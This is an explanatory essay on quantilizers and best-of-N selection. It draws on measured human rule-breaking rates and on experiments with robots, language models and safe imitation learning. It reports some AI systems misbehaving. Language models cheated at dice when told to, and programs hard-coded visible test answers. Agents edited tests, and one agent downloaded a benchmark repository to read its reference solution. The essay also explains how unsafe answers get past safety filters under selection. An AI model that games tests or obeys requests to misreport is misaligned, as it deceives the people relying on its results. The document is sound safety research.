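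The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. It bases its figures for individuals partly on audits of a statistical sample of returns, so they don't depend on what people admit or on whom the IRS already suspects. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports a projected gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022, or 15% of all tax owed. Understated tax on returns filed on time made up $539 billion of this. The IRS has delayed its next update, and EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the 2022 figures were still the latest in mid-November 2026.

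Misreporting varies widely with the type of income. People report wages with 99% accuracy. The net misreporting rate is about 55% for income on which the IRS receives little or no information from third parties, including some income from farms, rents and sole proprietorships.

Wage earners may be no more honest than farmers or landlords. Their employers withhold tax and report their pay to the IRS, so a false figure would be easy to catch. As with the lorries, a base distribution built from people who can't easily break a rule may contain very little rule-breaking. Designers can learn little from it about how the same people would report income that left no record.

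If each dollar of income counts as one act, p is roughly 1% for wages and 55% for the least visible income. A 0.1-quantilizer that learned from wage reporting would misreport at most 10% of the money, while one that learned from reporting of the least visible income could misreport all of it. If U were the size of the refund, it would favor misreporting. Misreporting also usually pays, since the IRS expects to recover only about $90 billion of the $696 billion.

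These are shares of money, so they can't show whether many people underreport a little or a few underreport a lot. The IRS based the projection on audits for tax years 2014 to 2016 and adjusted the results to fit 2022. Johnson, who started a research program on the subject at the IRS, also wants better measurement of what audits miss.

The tax gap also doesn't separate cheating from error. The Washington Times (2023) cites analysts who attribute much of it to people who try to comply but get complicated rules wrong. *Tax Fraud* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office, puts fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. That range comes from several simulations, including one of the shadow economy, so subtracting it from the tax gap wouldn't give the amount of honest error. A quantilizer wouldn't distinguish error from fraud anyway, because an honest mistake that lowers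 the tax bill scores as well as a lie that lowers it by the same amount.

### Dice games and delegated cheating

Researchers can tell exactly who lied in a laboratory game, which they rarely can from roadside counters or audits. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had Americans report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest player earned 35 cents and one who always claimed a six earned 60.

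Of the 152 people who reported their own rolls in the first experiment, 95% were honest. The others handed the task to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

| How participants instructed the program | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose the data to train it on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

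A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were nearly the same. The researchers think that people avoid cheating partly so as not to see themselves as dishonest, and that a dial or a dataset lets them get the money without spelling out a lie.

In the training-data condition, the one most relevant to quantilizers, participants chose among three sets of example reports. In one the reports always matched the rolls, in another they were always six, and in the third they sometimes exceeded the roll. About half the participants picked one of the two dishonest sets. Designers who estimated p from people who reported the rolls themselves would get 5%, but p could be ten times higher in demonstrations chosen by people with a stake in the outcome.

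Köbis and colleagues got a similar result in a supplementary experiment that let participants choose an agent after looking at its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in plain language for human and machine agents. The writers described about 10% of their instructions as requests for partial cheating and about 15% as requests for full cheating. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranked these instructions by expected payment would draw only from the requests for full cheating.

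A tax game shows even more clearly how often people stop partway. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as tax. Some of them told an agent to declare nothing. Of the human agents given this instruction, 26% declared nothing, 39% part of the income, and 35% all of it. Of the machine agents, 61% declared nothing and only 4% declared part.

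Since 26% of the human agents hid everything, a quantilizer that sampled from their behavior and ranked acts by money kept would hide everything at any q of 0.26 or less. At those values, it would never choose the more restrained partial lies told by the largest group of agents.

The machine agents in these experiments were language models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated fully at dice 98% of the time when told to, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Human agents obeyed the same instruction only about 40% of the time, although they earned more by obeying. Reminders about honesty usually stopped GPT-4. The other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls.

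The stakes were tiny, and participants could not collude. They also saw their rolls on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private, so 5% may understate how many would cheat unobserved. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which behavior in such games predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

### Measured rates in the bound

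With real values of p, the bound min(1, p/q) ranges from useful to empty. Protection vanishes once q is no larger than p.

| Violation | Measured p | Highest possible rate at q = 0.1 | Protection vanishes at q = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding on a US freeway | 70% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Going more than 10 mph over on a US freeway | 20% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Speeding on a British 30 mph road | 43% | 100% | 0.43 |
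| Going more than 10 mph over on a British 30 mph road | 4% | 40% | 0.04 |
| Not stopping fully at a stop sign (Connecticut) | 76% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Misreporting one's own die rolls | 5% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Choosing dishonest training data | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |

For ordinary speeding on a US freeway, a quantilizer provides no guarantee even at a q of 0.7, where it discards only the slowest 30% of driving. Any useful amount of selection therefore leaves the designers without protection against speeding. For misreported die rolls, however, a designer who could tolerate cheating in a quarter of cases could set q to 0.2.

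The dice game also reaches the bound exactly. Every honest player earned 35 cents and every cheat earned more, so all the cheats rank at the top. A 0.1-quantilizer that copied whole sessions and ranked them by payment would cheat in half of its sessions. With a q of 0.05 or less, it would cheat in all of them, even though most of the people it learned from were honest.

### Tolerated practice or real harm

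If common violations do no harm, designers may have little reason to care that an agent speeds on every trip. This view has some merit. *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, an observational study of California drivers, treats the stop sign as an example of a rule that people can break without stigma. Idaho lets cyclists roll through stop signs, and Streetsblog Chicago calls this practice by cyclists harmless. If that is right, cyclists who do it where it is still illegal are breaking the law without causing harm.

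According to the same article, rolling stops are dangerous in cars, which are fast and heavy and have blind spots. Bicycle Colorado agrees, and argues that widespread disregard for stop signs also teaches drivers to see traffic laws as optional. It cites 401 crashes at Colorado intersections in 2024, in which three people died. But that count includes crashes in which drivers ran red lights, so it doesn't show how much harm rolling stops do.

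The evidence on speeding is stronger. Campolettano and colleagues estimate that full compliance with speed limits on the streets they studied would save about 82 lives a year, roughly 30% of the deaths there. Their employer has an interest in the result, since its cars are designed to keep to the limit, but their model comes from independent research. In that model, each extra km/h raises the rate of fatal crashes by about 8%. They also cite research in which a pedestrian hit at 40 mph has a 45% risk of serious injury, compared with 22% at 30 mph.

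National crash statistics are less informative about mild speeding. NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026) classes 28% of fatal crashes in 2024 as speeding-related, but this category includes racing and driving too fast for the conditions. The 28% figure can't show how many people would have lived if everyone driving 3 mph over the limit had slowed down.

Applying the crash model to a normal curve fitted to speeds on British 30 mph roads gives a rough breakdown of the extra deaths from speeding. Drivers no more than 5 mph over the limit make up about three-fifths of all speeders and account for about a fifth of the extra deaths. Drivers more than 10 mph over are only 9% of speeders but account for more than a third. Mild speeding therefore does some harm in total, though each mild speeder adds little, and people who treat it as tolerated practice are right that it is much less dangerous than faster speeding.

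A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks driving by speed would sample from the fastest 10% of human driving. On the same assumptions, its fatal-crash risk on these roads would be about 3.9 times that of a driver at the limit. The average human driver's risk is about 1.2 times that of a driver at the limit, so the quantilizer's risk would be a little over three times the human average. That is well within the tenfold increase the guarantee allows, but such driving is hard to describe as tolerated practice.

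## Experiments that select among acts from a policy that sometimes breaks rules

The crash risk of a quantilizer on British roads has only been calculated, because no quantilizer has driven there. Some experiments give more direct evidence. In each, a program selects high-scoring acts from a source that sometimes does things the designers disapprove of. The researchers don't modify the source, which may be human players, a robot's control model or a language model.

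### Pinball players and the bumper trick

In the most direct test, from 2019, Carey built three tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted, and used recordings of people doing each one. In Mountain Car, the designer wants a car to get out of a valley as fast as possible, but the score rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, the designer wants a one-legged robot to keep moving forward without falling, but the score rewards leaning forward.

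In Video Pinball, the agent's score is the ordinary game score. A player can raise it by trapping the ball between two bumpers at the upper right and nudging the table to keep it bouncing there indefinitely, but the designer disapproves of this tactic. Carey's measure of true performance therefore subtracts a penalty, which the agent never sees, for the share of time the ball spends between the bumpers.

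Carey trained a neural network to imitate the highest-scoring fraction q of the recordings, for each of four values of q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01). Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

| Task | Human recordings | Recordings left at q = 0.01 | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
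|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 9 | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 38 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different otherwise |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 4 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers had better true performance than the optimizer in all three tasks. Only one quantilizer, in one task, clearly beat plain imitation, although the paper's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines.

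Video Pinball matters most here because the recorded players used the bumper trick themselves. It is also the only one of the three tasks where the 1/q guarantee applies, because its hidden cost can't be negative. Carey therefore expected quantilizers to do best there, but they did somewhat worse than imitation, and lowering q had no clear effect.

Even the game score didn't clearly rise as q fell, so the networks probably weren't playing like the best-scoring people. With q at 0.01, a network had only about four games to learn from. A network that played too poorly to hold the ball between the bumpers would also look well behaved, regardless of the guarantee. Because Carey measured the trick as a share of playing time, there is no violation rate to compare with p/q.

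### How soon a violation turns up

Later experiments mostly use best-of-N, which can return a violation only if one is among the N draws. If the draws are independent and each is a violation with probability p, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each draw has a probability p of 2% of breaking the rule, ten draws contain at least one violation 18% of the time, and 100 draws do so 87% of the time. If every violation scores higher than every lawful act, best-of-N breaks the rule at these same rates. If every violation scores lower, best-of-N breaks the rule only when all N draws are violations, which practically never happens with 100 draws. With 100 draws, the same base policy can therefore produce a violation rate anywhere from about zero to 87%, depending on how violations score.

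An exact example by Wahi shows how taking more draws can improve results before making them worse. Of five possible outputs, the one the scorer rates highest occurs on 0.5% of draws and has a true value of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average true value is 0.31 with a single draw, rises to about 0.68 with eight draws, and then falls towards 0.1 as the number of draws grows.

A quantilizer can do better than best-of-8 on the same five outputs. At q = 0.2 its average is 0.79, because it never returns the two lowest-scoring outputs, which best-of-8 returns about one time in six. But at q = 0.005 it always returns the highest-scoring output, which is flawed.

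### Robot arms that check their moves

Khattar and colleagues measured violations directly in their November 2026 robot study, the source of the soft version of best-of-N mentioned earlier. The base policy is a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. The arm has to move household objects while obeying rules about how to grasp them and avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands.

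The model proposes N short sequences of movements. Another simulation, the verifier, predicts what each sequence would do over the next five control steps and scores it, giving safety and progress equal weight. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence and then repeats the process. Unlike a quantilizer's proxy utility, this score includes a penalty for violations, so selection should reduce them.

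Khattar and colleagues ran 60 task cases ten times each, with N between 1 and 75. They compared three imperfect verifiers with a perfect one, which predicts using the same simulator that runs the robot. One imperfect verifier had random errors of about 10 cm in each coordinate of the objects' predicted positions. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

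| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| N = 75, errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| N = 75, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| N = 75, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| N = 75, all three errors pooled | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection with an imperfect verifier still reduced violations, but only about a fifth as much as selection with a perfect one.

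A score that favored violations could have led the robot to break a rule in nearly every episode. An episode contains up to 40 choices. If violations were spread evenly and independently over 40 choices, a rate of 10.3% per episode would mean that about 0.27% of proposed movements break a rule. A set of 75 proposals would then include at least one violation 18% of the time, and almost every episode would offer at least one.

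More candidates led to more violations on some tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, raising N from 30 to 75 increased violations from 10% to 18% on a group of tasks involving human safety. In a rerun with 18 repetitions per case, they rose from 13% to 20%. On a banana-placing task with an arm that responded too weakly, violations rose from four episodes in ten at N = 5 to eight in ten at N = 50. The robot completed this task every time, so counting completions alone would not have shown the increase.

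Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples can't show how often selection backfires. Khattar and colleagues cite similar results for task performance from *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), in which Bakshi and Bose found that planning with a reward learned from human preferences could cut the true return by up to 76%. Best-of-N with such a reward could also do worse than taking a single action.

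### Violations that pass the safety check

A robot can choose an unsafe movement in two ways. In what Khattar and colleagues call an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation, but the movement makes so much progress that it still has the highest total score. This can happen even with a perfect verifier. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier wrongly predicts no violation.

Designers could prevent accepted unsafe choices by discarding every candidate with a predicted violation before comparing progress. Khattar and colleagues tested this method on saved decisions from 40 of the cases, each with 75 candidates and errors in the predicted object positions. They applied it to the first five candidates, then to the first ten, and so on. The number of decisions where the chosen movement actually broke a rule rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

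The check fails because it can remove only the violations it detects. A larger set of candidates contains more violations that the verifier wrongly predicts to be safe, and the robot picks one of these whenever that candidate seems to make the most progress. Checking the same candidates again with the same verifier wouldn't help.

Part of the rise may come from which decisions were counted. With five candidates, the rule predicted that none would be safe at 268 decisions, and Khattar and colleagues left these out of the count. With 75 candidates, it always predicted at least one to be safe, so the larger count includes difficult situations that the smaller one omits. The comparison is cleaner for the two arm errors, because the number of decisions hardly changed with N. Missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded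 too strongly.

The same problem arises when a safety filter screens a language model's answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer that passes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze this arrangement in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. If 1% of sampled answers are unsafe but pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500.

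A filter that makes very few errors can still fail in this way. In their simplest case, unsafe answers that pass the filter have a total probability of ε, and a number of draws proportional to 1/ε is enough to make one of them the likely result. The increase could occur because unsafe answers appear among the candidates more often or because they outrank every safe candidate more often. Their experiments with language models separated these two causes and showed that the second drove the increase.

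Wachi and colleagues also prove that a system can limit the damage by keeping its choices close to the distribution of answers that pass the filter, as a quantilizer does. If 1% of the answers that pass are unsafe, a 0.1-quantilizer returns an unsafe one at most 10% of the time, however many candidates it examines. Their more general theorem, applied to the same quantilizer, gives a looser limit of about 31%. Under either limit, the system can still return unsafe answers that passed the filter.

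### Exploits that language models already produce

Language models can cheat at programming tasks without any selection. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that, before any further training, two models cheated on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests in about 3% and 4% of their solutions. After further training, including reinforcement learning, the rates were 38% and 41%.

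If the base rate of exploits is the same for every problem, ten independent draws would contain at least one exploit 26% of the time at a rate of 3%, and 34% of the time at a rate of 4%. If the exploits are concentrated in a few problems, most sets of ten contain none, but selection on those few problems is riskier than the average rate would imply.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed the available tests, then checked the passing programs for errors with a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second.

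Drawing more programs doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. On easy problems, the first few attempts usually include a good program. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even without counting the compute used to generate them. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a correct one, it was sometimes best not to use the model at all.

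However, selection need not increase cheating. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 89 command-line tasks. At each step, one language model proposed four or eight commands, and a more capable model picked the one most likely to make genuine progress. Successful attempts rose from 261 out of 356 to between 271 and 278 with one proposing model, and from 169 to between 186 and 207 with the other.

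The researchers tried two models for selecting among candidates, then used a version of one of them to check all 2,300 successful attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. The check found cheating in 0.9% of successes without selection and 0.7% with it. Cheating didn't increase with the number of candidates, as there were nine cases of it with four candidates and four cases with eight.

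This fits the arithmetic, because the selecting model judged whether a command made genuine progress. If it seldom ranks cheating first, extra candidates give it more alternatives that don't involve cheating. But the comparison is imprecise, because only four of the successes without selection involved cheating. Bhandari and colleagues also describe an ambiguous task on which the selecting model itself chose the shortcut. It picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public repository, then commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

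### Softer and more pessimistic selection

If the highest score is often wrong, soft selection can help by spreading the choice over several good candidates. In the robot experiments with 75 candidates, it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it responded too strongly. With errors in object positions, violations fell from 9.8% to 8.2%.

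These gains are useful, and the first is close to the 4.5% that a perfect verifier achieved. But each result uses a different degree of softness, picked from the four that Khattar and colleagues tested. A designer who had to choose one in advance should expect smaller gains. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit because it discarded useful information in the scores.

Khattar and colleagues also varied the relative weights of safety and progress. For errors in object positions, the best average result on saved decisions came from giving predicted safety no weight. With that weighting, the robot completed more tasks safely (47.7% instead of 45.5%) but also broke rules more often (9.2% instead of 8.5%). Tuning for average performance can therefore remove a safety score when its predictions are unreliable.

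*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests soft selection on 60,000 language model answers to a single prompt. Khalaf and colleagues made the scorer accurate except on the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. With about 50 draws or more, well-tuned soft selection earned roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. But the tuning procedure needs a sample of true rewards, so designers who want to use soft selection against rule-breaking would need a reliable way to recognize violations in at least some of the model's outputs.

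Yu, Wu and Block used a small language model and three sets of reasoning problems to test the pessimistic penalty that *From Curiosity to Caution* applies to atypical answers. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best value of N, then at N = 512.

| Problems | Score alone | Score with the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
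| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BBH-Hard. On two of the three sets, the system did best when it ignored the scorer and picked the most typical answer. This supports the idea behind quantilizers that ordinary behavior carries information missing from the score, but picking the typical act does not help when that act breaks a rule.

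### Has anyone quantilized a language model?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a quantilizer, under that name and with a chosen q, on a language model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* only proposes one, and its simplest version is best-of-N, which draws several outputs and returns the best.

The closest recent work is theoretical. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a version of best-of-N that penalizes density ratios above a chosen limit M. Its ideal form is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, sampling from the best-scoring 1/M of the model's outputs. They prove that its performance, measured by how often a judge prefers its answers to the model's ordinary ones, doesn't decline as the number of draws grows. The proof assumes that the scorer agrees with the judge on most pairs of ordinary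 answers. The theorem gives no protection against rule violations that the judge doesn't mind.

The programming experiment by Stroebl and colleagues is close to a test of a quantilizer, although they don't describe it that way. If programs that pass the tests score 1 and all others score 0, the first one to pass is a random pick from the top-scoring fraction, so the procedure is a quantilizer whose q is the model's pass rate on that problem. Suppose 20% of a model's programs pass, and 2% are wrong but still pass. A tenth of the programs the procedure returns are then wrong, which equals p/q if p counts only the wrong programs that pass. But q varies by problem and is smallest on the hard problems, where a passing program is most likely to be wrong.

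## Experiments that filter or reweight the training data

Unlike the experiments described so far, the ones in this section filter or reweight the recordings before a system learns from them. Researchers have tried this with simulated robots, one real robot and several language models. It might make the trained system break rules less often. It might also keep the system's acts further from the prohibition line, or keep its violation rate low when a later step selects the highest-scoring acts. A quantilizer depends on that last effect, but nearly every study measures only how often, or by how much, the trained system breaks rules without that selection step.

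### Learning from a few bad examples

Labeling every recording is expensive, but some bad ones are already labeled. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, mention toxic content that chatbot users report and black-box data from vehicles in accidents. Their method uses a small labeled set like this to estimate how much weight to give each recording in a much larger unlabeled set.

The unlabeled set mixes careful and reckless behavior in unknown proportions. Let g(a) be the probability of act a among careful demonstrators, b(a) its probability among reckless ones, and α the reckless share of the mixture. The act's probability in the unlabeled set is then u(a) = (1 − α)g(a) + αb(a). Rearranging gives the weight that turns the mixture into careful behavior:

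$$w(a)=\frac{g(a)}{u(a)}=\frac{1-\alpha\,b(a)/u(a)}{1-\alpha}.$$

A classifier trained to tell labeled bad acts from unlabeled ones supplies the ratio b/u. The more typical of the bad set an act scores, the lower its weight. The designers don't know α, but no act can have a negative probability after the subtraction, so α can't exceed u(a)/b(a) for any act. SafeDICE uses the largest α that this allows. This estimate of α is accurate if reckless demonstrators do at least one thing that careful ones almost never do.

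Suppose half of the recorded drivers are reckless:

| Act | Reckless drivers | Careful drivers | Unlabeled mixture | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive at the limit | 10% | 70% | 40% | 1.75 |
| Drive 5 km/h over | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Drive 15 km/h over | 60% | 0% | 30% | 0 |

Reweighting cuts speeding from 60% of trips to 30%, and the average excess from 6 km/h to 1.5 km/h. But driving 5 km/h over the limit keeps its full weight, because both groups do it equally often and the classifier can't use it to tell them apart. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks acts by speed would still speed on every trip, though by 5 km/h instead of the 15 km/h it would choose without reweighting.

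The method keeps a form of the 1/q guarantee. If the estimates are exact, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α), which is 2 here, so the multiplier for unforeseen harms at most doubles. The exponential weights discussed earlier have no such cap.

In a task with many steps, each act changes the situations that follow. SafeDICE therefore adjusts the weights so that the weighted examples match behavior an agent could produce. It then trains a network to imitate the unlabeled recordings, with each example counting in proportion to its weight.

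### Results with two kinds of demonstrator

Jang and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. The demonstrators were trained programs, some that took the safety cost into account and others that ignored it. The table compares plain imitation of the unlabeled runs with SafeDICE.

| Task | Unlabeled runs | Labeled bad runs | Runs that broke the limit | Return | Cost of the worst tenth of runs |
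|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5,000 | 80 | 48% → 34% | 100 → 100 | 393 → 404 |
| Walker | 2,000 | 10 | 22% → 0% | 98 → 100 | 531 → 125 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 50 | 38% → 24% | 100 → 100 | 328 → 309 |
| Goal | 2,000 | 50 | 38% → 21% | 94 → 92 | 110 → 93 |
| Button | 2,000 | 50 | 49% → 30% | 89 → 71 | 221 → 186 |

Violations fell on every task, and performance dropped sharply only on Button. The careful demonstrators there earned less than 40% of what the reckless ones did, so copying them was bound to lower performance. On Walker, SafeDICE also outperformed the alternatives when careful runs made up anywhere from 20% to 80% of the unlabeled set.

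Later selection could undo much of this. On four of the five tasks, more than 10% of runs still broke the limit, so the bound min(1, p/q) equals 1 for a 0.1-quantilizer that samples whole runs from the trained system, and every run it selects could break the limit. Such a quantilizer's average cost is capped by the cost of the worst tenth of runs, which fell by only 6% on Quadruped, while the average cost of all runs fell by 17%. On Cartpole the cost of the worst tenth rose slightly, which Jang and colleagues attribute to starting positions from which the cart can't avoid a violation. The training gave real protection against later selection only on Walker.

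The trained Walker stayed no further from the line than the careful demonstrators did. Its average cost was 69, compared with 56 for their runs and 152 for plain imitation. This is expected, because the weights are meant to recover the careful part of the data, and nothing in them would make the system more careful than that.

### When the labels cover whole runs

A run that breaks a rule may be mostly harmless, and a label on the whole run doesn't show which moment was bad. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) deals with this by comparing groups of short segments. Its model predicts a cost for each act and learns to give a group drawn from the labeled bad runs a higher average cost than a group drawn from the unlabeled ones. Averages over 128 segments are fairly reliable, even though individual segments may be misleading.

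Designers can discard every run whose predicted cost is above a threshold, or they can weight runs by predicted cost. The experiments used weights that shrink exponentially as predicted cost rises. Since predicted costs are never negative, no weight exceeds 1, and the 1/q guarantee still holds with a larger multiplier.

The researchers used 50 labeled bad runs and 200 unlabeled runs for each task. In three tasks, a simulated body had to move as fast as possible within a speed limit, and in three others it had to avoid hazards or boundaries. The table shows how far the average cost exceeded that of a reference program with access to the true rewards and costs, so zero means equally safe. Returns are scaled so that the reference program scores 1.

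| Task | Cost, plain imitation | Cost, SafeDICE | Cost, SafeMIL | Return, imitation → SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.97 → 0.99 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 10.2 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 39.2 | 1.08 → 0.94 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 1.70 → 1.46 |
| Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −10.3 | 1.02 → 0.95 |

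On the speed-limit tasks, SafeMIL removed nearly all of the excess cost with little or no loss of return. These tasks resemble speeding on the road because the fast runs in the data earned more than the lawful ones. The gains were smaller on Circle and Goal, and there were none on Button. Burnwal and colleagues report costs but not the share of runs that broke a limit, so the results show that total violation fell but not how often violations happened.

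They also report the excess cost of the worst fifth of runs, which limits how much excess cost a 0.2-quantilizer could incur. It fell from 128 to 5 on Ant and from 222 to 56 on Swimmer. On Swimmer, selection could therefore still bring back a good deal of speeding, even though the average excess was down to 10.

However, the careful runs came from the quarter with the lowest costs and the reckless ones from the quarter with the highest, so the data excluded the middle half, where borderline acts would mostly be.

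### Putting the borderline runs back

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) used a more realistic mixture. Its unlabeled set included every run that earned more than half of the highest reward, whatever the run's cost. With this mixture, SafeDICE did about as well as plain imitation on most of the six tasks.

They suggest that this happens because SafeDICE assumes every run is either low-cost or high-cost. That makes sense, since subtracting the worst drivers from a population leaves the moderate speeders in place. But it can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDICE was no better than plain imitation on four of the six tasks in the earlier study, which had no moderate runs. In those tests, it had only 200 unlabeled runs instead of the thousands that Jang and colleagues used, which may also have hurt its performance.

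OSIL, the paper's own method, learns a cost for each act and estimates the costs that will follow from it. It then trains the system to imitate the recordings while penalizing choices with high expected costs. Across all six tasks, it did nearly three times as well on safety as the best alternative, with similar returns. Like SafeMIL, it was measured by average costs and the costs of the worst fifth of runs.

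OSIL still depends on what the labeled examples cover. Its performance on the Circle task fell steadily as the researchers cut the labeled set from 50 runs to 5, and as they replaced more of it with ordinary runs. When they built the labeled set from runs that both broke safety rules and failed at the task, no method learned to be safe on either of the two tasks tested. There are many ways to fail at a task, so it is hard to learn from a small set of failures which ways break a rule.

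The labels would likely come from reports of misconduct, which is a problem for borderline acts. The examples these researchers give are accidents, red-light running and toxic messages, all of which people report. Nobody reports a driver for going 5 km/h over the limit on an empty road, so a method that learns only from reported misconduct will treat that driver as normal unless the designers also label mild violations.

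### Filters against weights on 38 tasks

Designers might instead label good examples. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten runs that score highly but may break the rules, ten that keep to the rules but may score poorly, and a large unlabeled set. It imitates the high scorers but is designed to stay within the range of acts that the safe demonstrators perform. It doesn't have to match how often they perform each act, so it needn't copy their slowness.

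A classifier estimates that range by learning to tell the safe runs from the unlabeled data. The filter rejects any act that looks less safe than about 99% of the safe demonstrators' acts. Seo and colleagues tested the same filter by itself and compared it with several kinds of weighting. The table shows their results averaged over all 38 simulated tasks.

| Training method | Tasks within the cost limit | Average cost (limit = 1) | Average return |
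|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the high-scoring runs | 5 | 1.81 | 0.55 |
| Imitate acts that pass the safety filter | 19 | 1.12 | 0.22 |
| Imitate acts that pass both a safety and a performance filter | 3 | 2.04 | 0.65 |
| Imitate the safe runs, weighted by resemblance to the high-scoring ones | 7 | 1.66 | 0.55 |
| Match the frequencies of both the safe and the high-scoring runs | 32 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
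| DexDICE | 31 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The safety filter alone kept the system within the limit on 19 tasks instead of 5, but it reduced the return by more than half. Matching the safe runs' frequencies kept it within the limit on 32 tasks, but also reduced the return a lot. DexDICE was almost as safe and reduced the return much less.

The method with two filters comes closest to the combination that matters for a quantilizer, since it removes what looks unsafe and then keeps what looks high-scoring. It broke the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks, and its average cost was higher than that of a system that only imitated the risky demonstrators. The weighted method learned only from safe runs, but favoring the parts that resembled high-scoring behavior still produced a system that broke the limit on 31 tasks.

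Neither method is a quantilizer, and imitation errors probably explain part of the result. With only ten safe runs, a system that puts most of the weight on a few moments has little data to learn from. Another likely cause is that these methods score each act separately, so they can keep a series of acts that each look safe but together lead somewhere dangerous. DexDICE uses the same safety filter but also accounts for where each act leads.

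These studies come closest to measuring distance from the line when they report cost as a share of the limit. DexDICE's cost averaged 0.69 of the limit, though it exceeded the limit on seven tasks. Staying further below the limit wasn't a goal, since the comparison treats a lower cost as no better once a system is within the limit.

A different method, *UNIQ* (2024), maximizes the statistical distance between the trained system and an undesired policy. This doesn't necessarily keep the system far from the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. A driver who always goes 1 km/h over the limit is statistically very different from one who goes 15 km/h over, but still breaks the law on every trip. Maximizing such a distance can also be unstable. Jang and colleagues considered maximizing the KL divergence from bad behavior but rejected the idea because the divergence has no upper limit.

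### A robot that learned from a person

The demonstrations in the simulated tasks came from existing collections or trained programs. Seo and colleagues also had a person steer a wheeled robot past two obstacles with a joystick. The operator recorded 114 runs, ten of them deliberately aggressive and ten deliberately cautious. Each trained system then made ten attempts, and the researchers measured the share of time it spent too close to an obstacle.

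A system that imitated only the cautious runs was too close 3.8% of the time and took 36 seconds to reach the goal. With the safety filter, the robot was faster, at 16 seconds, but it was too close 6.4% of the time and reached the goal without a collision in only six attempts. DexDICE reached the goal every time, in 17 seconds on average, and was never too close.

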